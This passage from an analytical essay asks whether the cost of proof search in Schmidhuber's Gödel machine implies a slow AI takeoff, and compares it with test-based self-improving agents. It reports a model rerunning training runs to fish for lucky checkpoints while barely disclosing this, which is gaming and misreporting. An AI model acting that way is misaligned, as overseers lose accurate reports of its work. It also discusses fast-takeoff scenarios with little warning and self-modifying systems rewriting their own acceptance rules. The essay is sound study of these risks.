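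The Hanoi program was also small, with a probability equivalent to about 33 bits, a length at which even blind search is feasible. OOPS also requires someone to supply a suitable sequence of tasks, because it does not generate easier tasks itself, and solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone. In a Gödel machine, reuse begins only after the first target theorem is proved, so it does not reduce the first term in the sum above.

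Schmidhuber calculates how far the method could go with the best possible hardware. A computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit of about $10^{51}$ operations per second per kilogram, might need at most a minute to find a program that adds 200 bits to earlier solutions and runs for $10^{20}$ steps. If the program added 300 bits instead, the search would take around $10^{21}$ years. The limit applies to what is new in each solution, so a long series of small steps could go much further than one large step.

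### The designer can supply useful theorems

The designer can also shorten the first search by giving the machine theorems that it would otherwise have to prove. A technique can then call a stored theorem by its number instead of deriving it. Suppose the derivation takes up 30 bits of an 80-bit technique, and the designer puts the theorem on a list of about 1,000. Choosing an item from this list takes about 10 bits, so the technique shrinks to 60 bits. In the earlier example, this cuts the search from 38,000 years to 13 days.

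Each theorem added to the list makes the others take slightly longer to select, so a longer list is not always better. Schmidhuber ends his main paper by asking which generally useful theorems to add, and he leaves the question open. Standard results in arithmetic and probability are safe choices, but the most valuable theorems would be about the machine's own software and about when it should stop searching. Its designers would have to prove those first, so they would do part of the search instead of the machine.

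The machine can also rewrite itself to add theorems to its axioms, but it must find a target theorem for that rewrite too.

### Theorem proving is hard for people as well

In his list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber considers the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard and that AI systems need human help at crucial points. He replies that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already rely heavily on automated search. He says that some proofs are hard to find, but that people and Gödel machines "face the same fundamental limitations".

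This is true of the limits of logic but not of search time, because mathematicians don't try all short programs in order of length. They have strong expectations about which step might work next, which in effect gives them a much better *P(w)*. This difference was a serious weakness in the reply in 2006, but AI systems can now predict which steps might work too.

One example is Goedel-Architect, which uses a language model to write proofs that the program Lean checks. It plans the definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) that a proof needs, and refines the plan as it goes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, cite its score of 99.2% on the test problems of miniF2F, a collection of formally stated mathematics problems, some from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People designed Goedel-Architect's method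 and it does not rewrite itself, so it is not a Gödel machine despite its name.

Learned guidance makes such a difference because it raises the probability of each correct instruction. If a language has 64 possible instructions, all equally likely, a proof technique of 17 instructions has a probability of $64^{-17}$, or about one in $5 \cdot 10^{30}$. If a trained model gives each correct instruction a probability of one half, the technique's probability is $2^{-17}$, or one in 131,072. With a million steps per attempt, the search falls from about $5 \cdot 10^{36}$ steps to $1.3 \cdot 10^{11}$. Even if the model needs a trillion operations per suggested instruction, running it adds only about $2 \cdot 10^{18}$ operations, or two seconds on the supercomputer in the earlier examples.

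Breaking a proof into lemmas also helps. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in $10^{46}$ tries. If the proof consists of ten lemmas of 100 steps, and a checker confirms each lemma separately, the model needs fewer than 400,000 tries on average, each a tenth as long.

A designer could use such a model in a Gödel machine from the start. Schmidhuber says his searcher is only one option and that the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher. The model would not have to be trustworthy, because the machine's proof instructions reject invalid steps. Unlike self-rewriting and reuse, learned guidance can shorten the search for the first proof.

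### What better theorem provers leave unsolved

The miniF2F problems are stated precisely in a formal language before anyone looks for a proof. A Gödel machine could use proofs of similarly precise statements for some rewrites, for instance to show that a new routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. It would still have to show how the saving affects its expected reward and compare that effect with the value of further search.

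The statement "This change makes a learned system more useful" is different, because proving it requires a formal definition of usefulness, a description of how the system behaves, and a model of the people, software and physical surroundings it will deal with. If the model leaves out something important, a valid proof may still lead to a harmful change. A better theorem prover doesn't supply any of these premises. Its search may also be less well guided here, since it has few earlier proofs of this kind to learn from.

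Self-improving theorem provers show the gap. Li and colleagues built an agent that writes Lean proofs and rewrites its own instructions, tools and workflow. The first version, which made a single attempt at each problem, solved 12.7% of the 244 miniF2F test problems, which the system had not used for selection. After 15 generations, the best version solved 45.1%. A comparison run that used the same practice problems throughout, instead of gradually harder ones, reached 32.0%.

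Lean checked every proof that counted as a success, but nobody proved that the agent's changes to itself were improvements, even though the task was theorem proving and a perfect checker was available. The system selected versions by how many problems they solved, which is empirical acceptance. Performance on the unused problems did not rise steadily from one generation to the next.

Accepting some risk of error doesn't solve the general problem either. Moser and colleagues extend their impossibility result to checks that may use random numbers and be wrong up to a third of the time. They also prove that no search procedure that always finishes is guaranteed to return a real improvement from every list of proposals that contains one. Proofs about particular programs are still possible under both results, but no general method can remove the need to choose suitable premises.

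### Schmidhuber's later views

In the interview from about 2011, Schmidhuber says that the constant slowdown is the only reason not to give up computer science research, since many real-world problems are so small that the slowdown matters. He still thinks it highly probable that, in the next few decades, an AI will improve itself to "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days. He lists the Gödel machine among the work that makes him think so.

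His practical research went in other directions. The 2013 design he co-wrote with Nivel and colleagues constrains the system's architecture to avoid the intractable parts of proof-based self-improvement. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber criticize research limited to whether an agent can prove that a given modification is beneficial. They think it matters much more where good modifications come from, and propose systems that learn this from experience under a teacher's guidance. They also doubt that proof-based systems are safe, because such a system might perfectly optimize itself for a flawed utility function, a risk that faster proof search would not remove.

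On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber says the overhead of proof search is why his group also worked on neural networks, which have no guarantee of optimality but are much more practical. He still expects a theory of practically optimal problem solving, perhaps after only small changes to the existing one. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), another paper he co-wrote, calls the proof search potentially intractable.

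## What the objection implies for a fast takeoff

Schmidhuber expects a fast takeoff even though he accepts that proof search can be slow. These views are compatible only if a takeoff does not have to wait for slow proofs. People who treat the objection to the Gödel machine as an objection to fast takeoff assume that a takeoff must wait for these proofs. They argue, roughly, that takeoff will be slow because a fast one requires many self-improvements in quick succession, a system must prove that each one is useful before making it, and such proofs take far too long to find.

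The second premise is true of Gödel machines by design, but there is little reason to believe it about AI systems in general. The usual arguments for a takeoff do not use it. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Yampolskiy describes a later version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues by induction that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, a long enough series of them ends in superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design successors. That assumption may be false, but it does not concern how a system checks its designs.

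Yampolskiy himself describes how a competent system could improve itself without proofs, by designing its own replacement and testing it. Several groups have since built small systems that work this way.

### Self-improvement by testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program through which a language model can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 coding tasks. If the version can still edit code, the system tests it on about 50 more, and it tests the best versions on 200 in total. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent.

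After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best.

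*Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes a comparison run in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Gains in that run tapered off quickly, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. The changes also worked with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.285 between the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores and the best results among each agent's descendants. Their own system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, and this measure had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 50, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants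 pass 30 of 50. A has the better score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher because B and its descendants passed 57% of their tests, compared with 43% for A and its descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from the same agent and ran 800 task evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine went from 40.0% to 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3%. That is 34 tasks against 32, too small a difference to mean much. The saving in computation is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of the saving may come from running modifications and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parent agents.

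Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects their system to Schmidhuber's. In their setting, anyone who knew the true long-run value of each agent's family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. But the theorem assumes that proofs "do not consume budget", so it can't answer an objection about the resources that proof search requires.

People still decided much in both systems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next modification. They made this procedure editable too. They found that what the system learned about improving agents for reviewing papers and designing robot rewards also helped with grading mathematics solutions. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

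| System | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | Language model, benchmarks, archive rules, choice of parents, instruction procedure |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and control logic | Language model, benchmarks, search method |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the instruction procedure | Language model, benchmarks, choice of parents in the main experiments |

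None of these scores is a current record. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives 93.9% on SWE-bench for Claude Mythos Preview. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites 78.3% on the 60-task set and 93.3% on Polyglot for the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving agent. The earlier experiments matter here because their agents improved without proving anything. They don't show that such improvement can continue for long, and they are far from a takeoff because the language model, which did most of the reasoning, never changed.

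### What a test costs

Testing isn't free either. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues compares the old and new versions on the same randomly drawn tasks and accepts the new one only if the evidence is strong enough. Let *μ* be the true gain in the success rate, *α* the accepted risk of adopting a change that is no improvement, and *β* the risk of missing a real one. For one simple test, the number of paired trials *n* is sufficient if

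$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the system may run a 5% risk of ever adopting a useless or harmful change, and spends half of this on its first attempt, so *α* is 0.025. If it should detect a real gain 90% of the time, *β* is 0.1. The bracket squared is then about 11.8, and *n* must exceed about 23.6/*μ*². The Huxley-Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run used about 0.65 processor-hours per evaluation, which gives a rough idea of the computing time:

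| True gain | Paired trials | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 5 percentage points | 9,500 | 12,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 236,000 | 310,000 |

With a thousand processors, confirming the 5-point gain would take about half a day and the 1-point gain nearly two weeks.

The formula gives a number of trials that is enough for this test, but another test may need fewer. Wu and colleagues also use a test that counts only the tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the versions differ on 10% of tasks, a rough calculation gives about 400 trials for a 5-point gain and 10,500 for a 1-point gain. The number of trials still grows with 1/*μ*², so a gain one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many.

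Testing takes substantial resources, but its demands grow differently from those of proof search, where ten more bits in the proof technique multiply the computation by a thousand. Testing would be feasible in a takeoff made up of large improvements. It would be difficult in one made up of thousands of tiny improvements, unless each test took very few resources or the system tested many changes together. Testing changes together could let a harmful one through with the good ones.

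A system can also skip the strict test and accept more mistakes. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the strict test, none of 2,000 runs did. But the strict test took about nine times as many trials and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. When the calculation had to be more accurate, the quick check made no mistakes, and the strict test only added trials.

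A system can also save effort by predicting which changes are worth testing. Darzi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 96 tested edits and used it to rank new ones. With the same total number of tests, their agent solved 87.0% of unseen programming problems, compared with 85.1% using the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents and 81.2% for the starting agent. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, and the predictions were only weakly related to the measured results.

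A long series of strictly tested changes faces a further limit, because each new attempt has to use a smaller share of the total allowance for error. This makes little difference at first. By the hundredth attempt, the 5-point gain in the example needs about 20,000 trials instead of 9,500. But Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence available to each attempt has a fixed upper bound, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, however long the system runs. To keep improving under a lifetime guarantee, a system must collect stronger and stronger evidence.

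### Limits on finding improvements

A test is useful only if there is something good to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

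GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its technique slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Neither model was asked for a proof, so the cost of proof search cannot explain either result.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one did better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. A system that accepted its own changes on such evidence would soon accumulate useless ones. A fresh test of the kind Wu and colleagues require would catch most of them, but would need the resources calculated above.

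Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

The experiment covers a single task, and its result may not hold for long. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on evaluations of public models, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. That matters for any system that improves by testing, because it needs tests that still show which version is better.

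AI companies are already using models to help develop language models, the part that the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines did not change. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026, according to the same article, that full recursive self-improvement, where an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not been achieved but might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

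Improvements may also get smaller as they accumulate. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to itself, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find the same pattern in most current systems that improve themselves without outside help, and note that the Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on benchmarks that people made. If a takeoff is slow, diminishing returns are a more likely reason than slow proofs.

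### A machine that waits for a proof

If someone did build a machine that never changes itself without a proof, its first rewrite would come after about *f/P(w)* steps. This search time delays the rewrite but doesn't limit how much the rewrite achieves. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a short proof is enough to justify replacing nearly all of the software.

The machine could therefore do nothing remarkable for a long time and then improve very quickly. The supercomputer in the earlier examples takes 13 days to find a 60-bit proof technique that needs a million steps to produce its proof. Suppose the resulting rewrite installs a much better initial bias that gives each of the next useful techniques a probability of one in a thousand. If these also need a million steps each, the machine finds each one in about $10^9$ steps, or a billionth of a second. Not counting installation time, it could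 make thousands of further rewrites within a second.

A fast takeoff in a Gödel machine is an inference from the design, and nobody has observed one. It would require a rewrite that greatly improves the proof search and has a proof short enough to find, and there may be no such rewrite. The first rewrite could just as well save a few processor cycles and lead to no further improvements. With a 100-bit proof technique, the wait would be 40 billion years, which rules out a takeoff for all practical purposes.

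Slow proofs don't imply a slow takeoff, even for a machine that needs them, because a long wait before the takeoff begins doesn't make the takeoff itself slower. The Global Optimality Theorem also makes a large first step somewhat more likely, since the machine skips a small improvement if installing it would delay a much better one for too long.

There might be little warning, too. The machine runs its original solver until the first rewrite, so its performance doesn't show how close the searcher is to a proof. By contrast, people can follow the scores of a system that improves by testing. The wait could also end suddenly if the designers gave the machine one of the language models that now find proofs with far less computation.

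### What a system loses without proofs

A system that relies on tests instead of proofs can modify itself sooner, but it gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee against harmful or short-sighted changes. That guarantee comes from the target theorem, which covers the rest of the machine's life rather than the sample of tasks in a test.

An agent's score only weakly predicts its descendants' results, so a test can miss the long-term effect of a change. A change that raises the score now can lead to a dead end. The ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected them. Pooling the results of descendants helps, but the system must first create and test those descendants.

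A change can also raise the score while causing harm that the benchmark does not measure. *Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that optimizing only for benchmarks could introduce security weaknesses, and that repeated self-modification could amplify a mismatch between the system's behaviour and what people want. The researchers ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour. Wu and colleagues' certificates limit how often a system adopts a change that fails to raise its chosen score, but not how bad those failures are. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator and the test data out of the system's reach, since it could otherwise rewrite the rules by which it accepts changes.

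The researchers could tolerate mistakes in the experiments because they could repeat every test and go back to an earlier version. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a single life, in which the environment does not reset and a bad rewrite may be permanent. An AI that modifies itself while acting in the world is closer to that situation. It could improve much faster than a Gödel machine, but it might not discover that a change was harmful until the damage was done.
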